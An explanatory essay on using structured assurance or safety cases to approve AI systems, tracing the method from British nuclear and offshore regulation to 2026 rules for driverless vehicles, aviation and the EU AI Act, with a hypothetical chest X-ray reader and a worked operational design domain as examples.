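# Assurance Cases for AI Systems as a Basis for Regulatory Approval

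## What an assurance case is and why learned systems strain it

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim in a stated context. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways in Britain have for decades submitted such cases to an approving authority, the public body (or an assessor acting for it) that decides whether a system may go into use. Authorities now face the same decision about systems built with artificial intelligence (AI). They can base it on an assurance case or require a person to check everything the system produces. Much of the dispute over approval is about which of these protects people better.

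Consider a hypothetical hospital group that seeks approval for an AI to read chest X-rays and issue the final report on those it judges normal. The system sees 10,000 films a month and clears 4,000 of them without a radiologist. The other 6,000 go to radiologists in the usual way. Reduced to three lines, the case for this hypothetical system might run:

- Claim: at these hospitals, the AI clears a film that shows serious disease no more often than a radiologist would.
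- Argument: the AI and the radiologists read the same past films, those films resemble the ones the hospitals take today, and an expert panel settled what each film showed, so the comparison is a fair guide to daily use.
- Evidence: the error counts from the comparison, the record of how the group picked the films, and the panel's findings.

A real case has many more levels. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes it as a hierarchy in which each step establishes a parent claim from smaller claims, or directly from evidence such as measurements and experiments. The international standard, ISO/IEC (2011), since replaced by a 2022 edition, also lists explicit assumptions among the contents. A folder of test reports lacks the argument that connects the evidence to the claims. If all the films in the hypothetical comparison came from the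 group's newest scanner, the error counts would be accurate but the claim would still be in doubt. Reviewers call a specific reason for doubt like this a defeater. The record of how the group picked the films counts as evidence because it addresses this doubt. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) calls such material backing evidence, which shows that the direct evidence, here the error counts, is credible.

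The words "in a stated context" matter as much as the three parts, because nobody can show that a system is safe everywhere and forever. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) limits its top-level claim for any AI system to operation within a defined scope, though the claim covers the system's whole life.

### From nuclear licensing to Piper Alpha

The method began in the nuclear industry. After the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale, in England, Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act 1959 and revised it in 1965. This legislation introduced site licences and the duty to produce a safety case, according to *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of six British industries. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still makes an adequate safety case a condition of the licence, and in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content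 of Safety Cases* (2022) it tells its inspectors to expect a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence.

The offshore oil industry adopted the method after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a large production platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. A public inquiry under the Scottish judge Lord Cullen traced the first leak to simultaneous maintenance work on a pump and its safety valve, according to Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster*. Poor management was behind the leak. Cullen recalled 25 years later that the platform had no procedure for handing over between shifts and that its permit system for hazardous work was inadequate and often ignored (Drilling Contractor, *Drilling Ahead*). The inquiry's report of November 1990 made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. The first, which Thompson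 and Taylor quote in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), was that the law should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation.

Regulations to that effect followed in 1992. After a transitional period ended on 30 November 1995, nobody could lawfully run an installation on the British continental shelf unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, had accepted its case. Barrell (1992), who headed HSE's offshore division, explained what was new about this in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*. Chemical plants on land already had to submit safety reports under 1984 rules, but those reports only had to give certain information. An offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate, and the regulator had to accept or refuse the demonstration. The burden of proof lay with the operator, who had to show that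 it had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable, which means taking every precaution except those whose cost is out of all proportion to the risk.

It is hard to establish whether the change made anyone safer. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) put the industry's costs at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995 and reported a substantial reduction in risk. Outside researchers surveyed managers and workers, who were mostly favourable, but HSE itself derived the risk figures from a limited number of the operators' own cases. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation by safety case works better than regulation without it. They add that aviation has extremely low accident rates, although aircraft certification does not require safety cases. Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining "Safety Case"*,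 defends the method but concedes that major accidents are too rare for a regulator to measure its effect by counting them. Industries had a decent reason to adopt the safety case, since it seemed better to write the reasoning down than to leave it in people's heads, but that does not prove the method makes anyone safer.

### Prescriptive and goal-based regulation

Cullen's reform was part of a wider move from prescriptive to goal-based regulation. Penny and colleagues illustrate the difference with the example of a cliff. Prescriptive regulation would require the owner to install a one-metre-high rail at the edge, whereas goal-based regulation would require the owner to keep people from falling over but not specify how.

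They find three faults in prescription. An owner who has put up the rail has met the law's requirements, so if somebody falls anyway, the regulation and the people who wrote it are to blame. Prescriptive rules are also based on past experience, so they may be useless for a new kind of design or even create new dangers. And they reflect best practice at the time they were written, so they can eventually prevent a company from adopting something better. The second and third faults matter especially for AI, where there is little past experience to draw on and practice changes within months.

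Goal-based regulation takes more work, and much of it falls to the regulator. An inspector can check the rail with a tape measure, but enforcing the goal means judging whether an argument is good, and each applicant may bring a different one. The draft British rules for air traffic software that Penny and colleagues described addressed this by limiting what would count as an acceptable argument and setting five levels of rigour, with higher levels required where the risk was higher. HSE relied partly on more staff. Its offshore division started in April 1991 with about 100 people and aimed for about 400 by April 1994.

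Hopkins regards a competent and independent regulator as indispensable, and cites as a warning the Royal Air Force Nimrod that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The aircraft's safety case failed to identify the hazards that led to the crash, and the Air Force had approved it itself, with no outside regulator to challenge it. This is strong evidence that an unexamined case is worth very little, but it does not show whether goal-based rules need more skilled regulators than prescriptive ones do. Many people assert that they do, but Holloway and Johnson (2014), of NASA and the University of Glasgow, treated this as an open question and sketched experiments that might answer it.

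The British government report *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation* finds that most regimes combine goals with rules. Hopkins points out that a safety case regime can keep many fixed rules, such as those on which incidents an operator must report. Regimes can also move back toward rules over time. Thompson and Taylor count 17 regulations in the offshore rules of 1992 and 41 in those of 2015. They also complain of 800-page safety cases that are little use to anyone except regulators and safety professionals.

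A law that requires a radiologist to read every film prescribes a method. Anyone can check compliance, but the hospital has complied once the radiologist signs, whether or not the reading caught anything. A hospital group that asks an authority to accept an assurance case instead is asking to be held to the law's goal, which is detecting disease.

### What machine learning changes

Safety cases were developed for machines that their designers could explain, and much of their strength comes from that. Bloomfield and Rushby show why by calculating how little testing alone can establish. If a system has handled *n* demands without failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will handle another *n* without failure is only about one half. (If every failure probability was equally likely at the outset, Bayes's rule gives (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), which is close to one half for large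 *n*.) So if the hypothetical X-ray system cleared 4,000 films in a month and every one was truly normal, that record alone would give roughly even odds of a second perfect month. For the critical functions of an airliner, where the tolerable failure rate is about one in a billion hours, testing alone would take about 115,000 years.

Engineers close this gap by examining the design. They check that the specification captures what the system is required to do, that the implementation matches the specification, and that nothing else in the implementation does harm. If these checks make them 95% confident that the system contains no faults, then according to Bloomfield and Rushby, *n* hours of testing without failure support a forecast of about 10*n* more hours without failure.

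Machine learning removes most of that multiplier. Nobody writes down, in terms of pixels, what a normal chest looks like. Developers show a neural network a large number of labelled films, and a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs fit the labels. The hypothetical hospital group can easily state its requirement that the system not clear a film showing serious disease, but it cannot trace that requirement through a specification into the weights, because there is no such specification. Researchers have begun to link clusters of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby, in their 2025 revision, judge that this falls some way short of the understanding that assurance needs. Confidence in the network therefore has to come mainly from tests, which yield a probability. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*,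 makes that point about generative AI, and it applies equally to a program that sorts X-rays.

Test results also hold only for inputs like those in the test. For the statistics to work, the testers must draw their cases at random from the conditions of actual use and know the right answer to each. Both are hard with X-rays, where the right answer usually comes from other radiologists, who also make mistakes. It is also unclear which inputs a neural network will process alike. Researchers have deliberately changed images too slightly for a person to notice, yet enough to flip a classifier's output. Classifiers can also fail when nobody is attacking them. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across its path. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its sensors' classifiers labelled her a vehicle, then "other", then a vehicle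 again, later a bicycle, then unknown, and the software never worked out where she was heading. Bloomfield and Rushby blame a particularly poor method of combining the sensors. They say better methods have replaced it, though nobody yet knows how to provide assurance for those either.

Some relevant conditions never reach the test plan because nobody thinks to mention them. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) identifies unstated assumptions about context and unknown edge cases as the problems that an assurance case for AI has to expose. Shaw describes a chemical company that moved its plant operators into a central control room and then had less control than it expected. The operators had been detecting faults on their rounds from signs that no instrument recorded, such as a change of sound or a whiff of oil. A hospital that stops having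 radiologists read 4,000 films a month may lose similar information, so it would be wise to ask them beforehand what else they notice.

Anyone who forecasts from test results assumes that the future will resemble the past, and two things can break that assumption after approval. One is drift, a change in inputs, users or surroundings that makes the earlier results less representative, such as when the hospitals buy new scanners or a new respiratory disease arrives. The other is a change to the system itself. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. According to Shaw, the company's first explanation was essentially that it had validated its last code release in February and had since sent out only data. That defence is even weaker for a learned system, because its behaviour comes from data. A developer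 who retrains the X-ray model on last year's films may change no code and still produce a model that behaves differently from the one the authority approved.

### A person in the loop or on the loop

Bloomfield and Rushby respond to these problems by trusting the learned component as little as possible and putting a simpler, well-understood guard around it. This works well for an AI-controlled drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace, because an ordinary navigation system can detect when the drone is about to leave and override the AI. It works badly for perception, because a conventional program can check that a file contains an image of the right size but not that a lung is clear. The guard for a system that reads films therefore has to be another reader, most obviously a radiologist.

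Two readers of a scan are usually better than one, but it is difficult to say how much better. If each missed one case in 10,000 and their misses were independent, together they would miss one in 100 million. But no feasible test can validate that independence, and there is no strong reason to expect it, since some cases are hard to interpret. Bloomfield and Rushby make this point about paired machines. It is at least as plausible for an AI paired with a radiologist, since a faint shadow that the AI misses may well be one that a tired radiologist misses too.

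A human in the loop must review or approve each output before it takes effect, whereas a human on the loop supervises the running system and can intervene, but does not approve each output.

In the hypothetical hospital group, a human in the loop would mean that a radiologist reads all 10,000 films, including the 4,000 that the AI would have cleared. The group is asking instead for a human on the loop, which means that those 4,000 reports go out without a radiologist reading the films, while someone monitors the system's performance and has the power to stop it. If the AI were wrong about one in every thousand films it cleared, four patients a month would wrongly receive a normal report. No radiologist would have seen those films, so the group's case has to explain how anyone would discover the errors.

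## What approving authorities now ask for

Regulators of road vehicles have gone further than most in writing assurance cases for AI into law. A driverless taxi steers and brakes without anyone approving each movement, so its maker, like the hypothetical hospital group, has to explain how people would discover errors when nobody checks each output. In 2026 the United Nations and California both made a safety case the central part of the maker's application. Requirements elsewhere are looser. The European Union's general law on AI requires extensive documentation but no argument connecting the documents, and the US federal government does not approve driverless cars in advance.

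### The United Nations rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in which governments agree technical rules for vehicles, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The two texts, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, have the same technical content but different legal force. Both apply to any system that performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain (ODD), the written conditions under which the system is designed to operate and outside which it must not operate. They cover cars with no driver and cars whose driver must take over on request, but not adaptive cruise control and similar aids, which a driver must supervise throughout.

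Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, calls the safety case the text's "center of gravity". The maker must set out claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. To do so, it must state the safety objectives, identify the hazards and what it has done about each, and show that the tests cover the conditions in the ODD. The maker must also run a safety management system, meaning the company's standing arrangements for controlling risk from development through the years after sale. Internal and external auditors must check those arrangements periodically.

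The vehicle's maker must provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Simulation gets special attention because it lets the maker try thousands of dangerous situations that it could never stage on a road, and because the results are worthless if the simulated world behaves differently from the real one. The maker therefore has to show how far its simulation tools can be trusted. The authority judges whether the test environments suit the claims, and it may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. Once the vehicles are on sale, the maker must monitor them, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and revise its list of hazards accordingly. Each vehicle carries a recorder that gives investigators data.

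The draft is a fairly pure example of goal-based regulation and sets no pass mark for these requirements. It says, for example, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" (ADS stands for automated driving system), but it gives no permitted collision rate and requires no particular technology. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. His remarks appear in the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), part of an online catalogue of the forum's papers.

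The nearest thing to a standard is a comparison with people. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a system must match or exceed a competent human driver, and the drafts add the word "careful". This driver is still rather loosely defined. On 31 May 2026, less than a month before the vote, Britain was still proposing explanatory wording, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises. Under that wording, the manufacturer would explain how it determined and applied the human level, allowing for national differences, either by comparing the system with a reference driver or by examining the system's behaviour. The applicant would therefore help choose the benchmark the authority uses, and two manufacturers could win approval against different benchmarks. The hypothetical hospital group has the same difficulty,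 because its claim compares the AI with "a radiologist". That could mean a chest specialist at nine in the morning or a generalist at the end of a night shift, and the group would have to choose one and defend the choice.

Definitions that look minor also affect what an assurance case must cover. In May 2026 an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Some delegates asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the meeting postponed the question until July. The draft already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists, so manufacturers would have had to account for animals such as deer even without the change.

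Governments were still finding gaps in the texts months after adopting them. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a British paper of 30 September which found that some requirements had no matching assessment and some assessments had no matching requirement. A Japanese paper from October deals with "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model both perceives the road and decides what to do. These systems adapt flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but investigators can see little of how they reach a decision, and may be unable to reproduce a failure or trace its root cause after an accident. Japan proposed listing the problems first and amending the rules later. That order is sensible, but for now makers of these systems must write safety cases under rules that do not address the systems' main weakness.

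A guidance document is meant to help with some of this. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft covers how to define an ODD, how to structure a safety case and which events a manufacturer must report. Some countries wanted to finish it early, but others feared that this would disrupt their national consultations. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum may adopt it in March 2027. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules but described them as the beginning of a framework and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

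### Binding regulation and voluntary template

Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. These countries use type approval, under which an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, explains that the regulation binds the countries that apply it and that they recognise one another's approvals. A maker whose safety case satisfies the authority in one country can therefore sell in the others. This avoids much duplicated work, but it also exposes every member to vehicles approved by the least demanding authority.

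Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each government decides through its own lawmaking whether to adopt all, some or none of it. Governments may also set stricter rules. Where a government adopts the regulation, the reviewer would be whichever assessor that government designates.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force, despite the vote in June. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) told the members of the 1958 agreement that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, by 30 January 2027. It would take effect on the day it counts as adopted, though a member may accept it but give notice that it will not start applying it on that date. UN News reported in June that the new rules would enter into force in roughly a month,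 which does not fit this procedure. That many objections seem unlikely, since the EU and Britain were among those that congratulated the drafters in March. The EU has also had its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), and Covington's lawyers expect it to take up the UN regulation soon.

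### California's three permits

California's rules cover a smaller territory and are much more specific. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted them on 28 April 2026, with some provisions taking effect at once and others over the following months, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company that wants to run driverless cars needs three permits, one after another. The first allows testing with a safety driver, the second allows testing without one, and the third, the deployment permit, allows operation beyond testing. Companies may not charge passengers during testing. To qualify for the next permit, a company must drive a minimum number of miles on public roads in autonomous mode, spread throughout the intended operational design domain.

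| What the company wants to do | Cars and light vehicles | Low-speed vehicles | Heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test without a driver | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 10,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
| Deploy without a driver | 50,000 miles of driverless testing | 10,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
| Amend a deployment permit | 25,000 miles | 10,000 miles | 250,000 miles |

A truck company must drive 500,000 miles at each testing stage, and up to 400,000 of them may be outside California if the company files the same reports the state requires for testing in California. A car that needs a person in the seat, ready to take over, can go straight from testing with a safety driver to deployment.

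These distances can expose a bad system but are far too short to prove that a system is good. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that 50,000 miles without a failure give only about even odds of another 50,000 without one, and American drivers cover roughly 80 million miles for each road death. An applicant must report its collisions, hard braking, system failures and, for driverless vehicles, cases in which a car stopped in a traffic lane and needed rescue. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets no maximum for any of these, so most of the assurance has to come from the safety case.

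The company needs a safety case from the first permit onward. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the case to show that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The case must cover functional safety, safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. Functional safety covers failures, such as a broken sensor. Safety of the intended function covers harm caused by inadequate design when nothing has broken, such as when low sun dazzles a working camera. Operational safety includes how the company runs its fleet. The article defines cybersecurity but not AI safety. Its requirement to follow "relevant standards and best practices" gives the company little guidance on AI safety, where standards are newest.

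These five areas cover a list of 14 topics, from vehicle maintenance and remote assistance to misuse by passengers. An applicant that leaves one out must justify the omission. For some topics, the applicant must provide specific evidence. When a company describes its safety management system, it must give examples of incidents that the system detected and say how staff dealt with them. A company that uses remote assistants must state the average and maximum delay on the link to the vehicle and describe how it tested that operations remain robust despite the delay.

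However, the DMV receives a "comprehensive description" of the safety case and a description of the evidence, and the rules do not require the company to submit the complete case. The department may ask for more information and consult outside experts. The fee for a deployment application is $3,275, which will not pay for many hours of expert review. Like Britain's offshore regulator before it, the DMV will probably need more expert staff to judge these cases.

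The company must also define its ODD and certify that its vehicles are "designed to be incapable of operating in the autonomous mode" outside it. This is stronger than a promise to stay inside the ODD, because the limit must be built into the vehicle. Since fog can set in mid-journey, the company must describe its fallback, the safe state or substitute process for when the system cannot continue. For example, the vehicle might pull out of traffic and stop, or a remote driver might take over. Local authorities must receive the ODD in writing, with a list of the roads and the days and hours of operation. Every plan or report must be signed under penalty of perjury.

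The DMV has 30 business days to say whether an application is complete. It must then approve the application if the company has supplied everything required and has done enough testing to satisfy the DMV that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Before approving an application for driverless vehicles, it must give the public 30 days' notice. Test permits last two years, but a deployment permit remains valid until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. A robotaxi company must also meet separate requirements of the California Public Utilities Commission, according to another post on Inside Global Tech (2026).

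If the hypothetical hospital group had to go through similar stages, radiologists would at first read all 10,000 films a month, and only the evaluators would see the AI's reports. The group would then clear a limited number of films without a radiologist, under a trial permit, before it could apply to clear all 4,000.

### Changing or losing a California permit

Seven kinds of change require the company to apply for an amended deployment permit and wait for approval:

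- a different level of automation;
- a new type of road;
- a new geographic area;
- a maximum speed more than 15 miles per hour higher;
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on bad weather;
- a new make or model of vehicle;
- different days or hours of operation.

The company must submit an updated description of its safety case with the application, along with the extra test miles in the table above. New software is not among the seven, so a company that retrains its driving model but keeps the same roads, speeds and hours can apparently put the new version on the road without an amendment. The company has certified that it will update the system as necessary to improve safety, and it would risk immediate suspension if an update added functions missing from its application. Still, the rule focuses on where and when the vehicle drives, although new weights may matter more than a new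 street for a learned system. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead approves plans for later changes in advance.

After approval, the DMV can respond to problems with graduated restrictions. Earlier regulators could face a choice between a warning and a complete ban, which is hard to impose over a moderate problem. Under the new rules, the department can cut the number of vehicles in an area, shrink the ODD by place, road type or weather, reduce the hours, or put a person back in the vehicle. The DMV's announcement also mentions speed limits, which the article does not name but its open-ended list permits. Normally the company gets 30 days' written notice. The department can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard, meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before anyone could complete an investigation. The restriction ends once the company has submitted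 data showing, to the department's satisfaction, that it has fixed the problem.

To know when to use these powers, the DMV receives quarterly reports on mileage, system failures and stranded vehicles, and copies of the crash reports that companies send to the federal government. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marked it as urgent.

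### Britain and the US federal government

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a national authorisation system. The transport secretary may authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally in the places and circumstances for which its maker intends it. The secretary must also publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", almost the UN's phrase. As well as opening the market, authorisation means that the person in the driving seat is generally no longer liable for how the car drives, and a company takes over that responsibility.

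The Act leaves the contents of an application largely to later regulations. The 2022 joint report that led to the Act, by the Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart, recommended that each applicant submit a safety case. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027. It also planned small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026, under a separate permit.

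In the United States, the federal government does not approve cars before sale. Makers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which by law must be specific and objective, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces those standards afterwards. A safety case fits badly into this arrangement because it has no pass mark for makers to certify against. NHTSA helped draft the UN template and asked for public comment on it, partly to inform "any future domestic actions", according to its *Notice and Request for Comment*. Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations.

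NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and opened a public comment docket on 31 July 2026 to ask what it should cover. The 15 possible chapters include the safety case, safety management, remote assistance and monitoring after deployment. The agency will publish draft chapters one at a time, then combine them. Comments close on 31 July 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which cites the agency's presentation. Companies will not be required to follow the guidance, but a court or state regulator might ask why a company ignored it.

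### Documents without an argument

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. Its approach builds on an EASA concept paper that sets objectives for each stage of development. For example, an applicant must define the conditions in which the model will operate and show that the training data represent those conditions and that the trained model performs well on data it was not trained on. EASA then judges compliance with each objective separately.

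EASA's list of objectives implies an argument, since EASA has decided in advance that a system which meets them is trustworthy enough. The applicant supplies the evidence and need not write its own top-level argument. Aviation has long certified aircraft in roughly this way with an excellent record, but that record is based on conventional components rather than learned ones.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is much broader. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring staff or scoring credit as well as AI in products such as medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements for risk management, data quality, accuracy, human oversight and similar matters. For most of the uses that the Act lists, the provider does this check itself, without outside review. If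 the AI is part of a product that already needs outside assessment, the independent assessor for that product, called a notified body, also checks the AI. Under the 2024 text, the hypothetical X-ray reader would belong to this group. Once a system passes, the provider signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and may sell the system throughout the EU.

The technical file must describe the system, its development, its data, its tests, its known limits and its risk management. In it, the provider must explain its main design choices and why its performance measures are appropriate. The file must also include a post-market monitoring plan for collecting data on the system's performance throughout its life. The provider must report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the outset do not require a new assessment.

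A good safety case would draw on nearly all of these documents, but the Act does not require anyone to connect them in an explicit argument that the system is acceptably safe for its use. The supplier of the hypothetical X-ray reader would have to describe its test films and report its error rates, but not explain step by step why they support its safety claim. A careful notified body would ask for that explanation, whereas a provider assessing itself would have to think of the question on its own.

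An amendment to the Act called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI, the National Law Review reported that month. These duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | What the applicant submits | Who judges | What approval permits | Explicit argument? | Position in early December 2026 |
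|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Safety case, audited safety management, test evidence, monitoring arrangements | National type-approval authority | Sale in all countries applying the regulation | Yes | Objections possible until 30 January 2027 |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Largely the same | Whoever each country designates | Whatever national law provides | Yes | Adopted; a template without direct force |
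| California | Description of safety case, test mileage, incident data, signed certifications | DMV, with outside experts if it wishes | Testing, then deployment, within the stated ODD | Yes | Adopted, with some provisions phased in |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Mostly left to regulations | Transport secretary | Self-driving in authorised places and circumstances | Recommended by the Law Commissions | Full scheme planned for late 2027 |
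| NHTSA guidance | Nothing compulsory | Nobody in advance | No approval involved | Possible chapter of voluntary guidance | Comments open until at least 31 July 2027 |
| EASA proposals | Evidence for each objective | EASA | Use in certified aviation products | No, the objectives stand in for it | First consultation closed in February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical file and monitoring plan | The provider itself or a notified body | Sale throughout the EU | No | Duties begin in December 2027 and August 2028 |

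## Writing down where and when the system may operate

An assurance case supports its claims only in a stated context, and for an automated system the operational design domain (ODD) supplies most of that context. California's rule that a vehicle must be incapable of driving itself outside its ODD makes sense only if the limits are precise enough to build into the vehicle. The hypothetical X-ray reader needs the same precision. "Adult chest X-rays" does not settle whether the AI may clear a film of a 95-year-old, taken in bed on a portable machine that the AI's developers never included in testing.

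The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from the car industry. J3016, the driving automation standard from the engineers' association SAE International, defines it as the operating conditions in which a system or one of its features is "specifically designed to function". BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, reproduces the 2018 version of SAE's definition and its notes, which mention surroundings, geography, time of day and certain kinds of traffic or road. Because the definition applies to each feature, one car can have an ODD for motorways and a different one for traffic jams.

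That definition gives no format for the conditions. *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) provides one, sorting the conditions into three groups. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as lanes, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include weather, dust, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle itself. Each group divides into finer attributes. Weather, for example, includes rainfall, which includes light rain, defined as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. A developer may stop at any level, but a broad attribute includes everything under it, so an ODD that allows "rain" also allows a cloudburst.

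ISO also distinguishes the ODD, which specifies the product, from the target operational domain, which describes where the product will work. The two rarely match. The target domain of the hypothetical X-ray reader is everything the hospitals' scanners produce, including films of children and of patients too ill to stand. The developer has to provide a fallback for any conditions in the target domain that the ODD leaves out.

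### Drawing the limits

The writer of an ODD starts by identifying the attributes that affect the system's performance. Radiologists and radiographers could readily name several for chest X-rays. Age changes how the bones and heart look. The heart looks larger when the beam enters from the front, as it usually does for a patient in bed, than when it enters from the back. Manufacturers process their images differently, and patients from an emergency department are more likely to be seriously ill than those referred by a family doctor.

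Each attribute then needs a range that any two people would apply in the same way. "Good image quality" is too vague, but "the image shows the whole of both lungs" is nearly precise enough. ISO requires objective boundaries for this reason, and lets the writer combine statements of what the domain includes, what it excludes, and what it allows only on a condition. In one of its examples, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. Both 60 km/h and rain are therefore acceptable, but not together. Limits can also involve time, such as no more than two minutes of heavy rain.

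A simple tree of attributes has no obvious way to express a rule that links two branches. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that an ODD needs something more general, and points to ontologies, which are formal descriptions of things, their properties and the logical relations between them.

The writer must also decide how to treat conditions the document doesn't mention. A permissive ODD allows everything it does not exclude, while a restrictive one allows only what it includes. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025), which sets out ODDs in a form that software can check, does not cover permissive definitions. A restrictive ODD is better for a safety case because a scanner that the hospitals buy next year stays outside the domain until somebody tests it and adds it.

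A restrictive ODD for the hypothetical X-ray reader might look like this:

| Attribute | Hypothetical limit | How the system checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18 to 84 years | Date of birth in the image file |
| View | Patient standing, beam entering from the back | Label in the image file, confirmed by a second program that examines the image |
| Scanner | Models A, B, C and D, with the software versions tested | Label in the image file |
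| Referral source | Family doctors and outpatient clinics | Electronic request |
| Exclusions | Pacemaker or other chest implant, earlier chest surgery, part of a lung missing from the image | Electronic request and second program |
| Excluded combination | Age 75 or over on scanner model D | Image file |
| Anything else | A radiologist reads the film, as also happens when a check fails or gives no answer | Automatic routing |

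In this hypothetical case, the limits exclude model D images of patients over 75 because the test films included only 40 of them, although there were plenty of films of patients over 75 and plenty from model D. Suppose that 7,000 of the 10,000 films a month fall inside these limits. The AI clears 4,000 of those, and radiologists read the other 3,000 along with the 3,000 that fall outside.

### The whole system and its learned part

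In its concept paper on machine learning, the aviation regulator EASA asks applicants to define an operational domain for the whole system and reserves the term ODD for the conditions that the learned component must handle. A pilot would describe the operational domain in terms of weather, altitude and airspace. The ODD needs details that a pilot wouldn't mention, such as the brightness and contrast of a camera image or blur from vibration. The applicant has to trace the ODD's parameters back to those of the operational domain where they correspond.

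The component's range is usually the same as the system's or narrower. It might be narrower because the model performs well enough only in better weather than the aircraft can fly in. In exceptional cases the component's range is wider, because training beyond a limit can improve performance near it. The developers of the hypothetical X-ray reader might train it on patients up to 90 so that it reads the films of 84-year-olds better, although the system would never clear a film of anyone over 84. The referral source is part of the system's domain but does not appear in the image, so only the software around the AI can enforce limits on it.

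EASA prescribes no format for either document. The master's thesis *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (Werner, 2025) offers tables based on ISO 34503 and a procedure for translating each system-level attribute into what the component perceives. The procedure was tested on an open-source system that keeps aircraft from colliding, and it gave a more detailed ODD than others had written for the same task. The framework was later presented in a journal article, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner et al., 2026). More detail makes an ODD easier to test against but does not prove that the ODD is complete.

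### Attributes nobody thought to list

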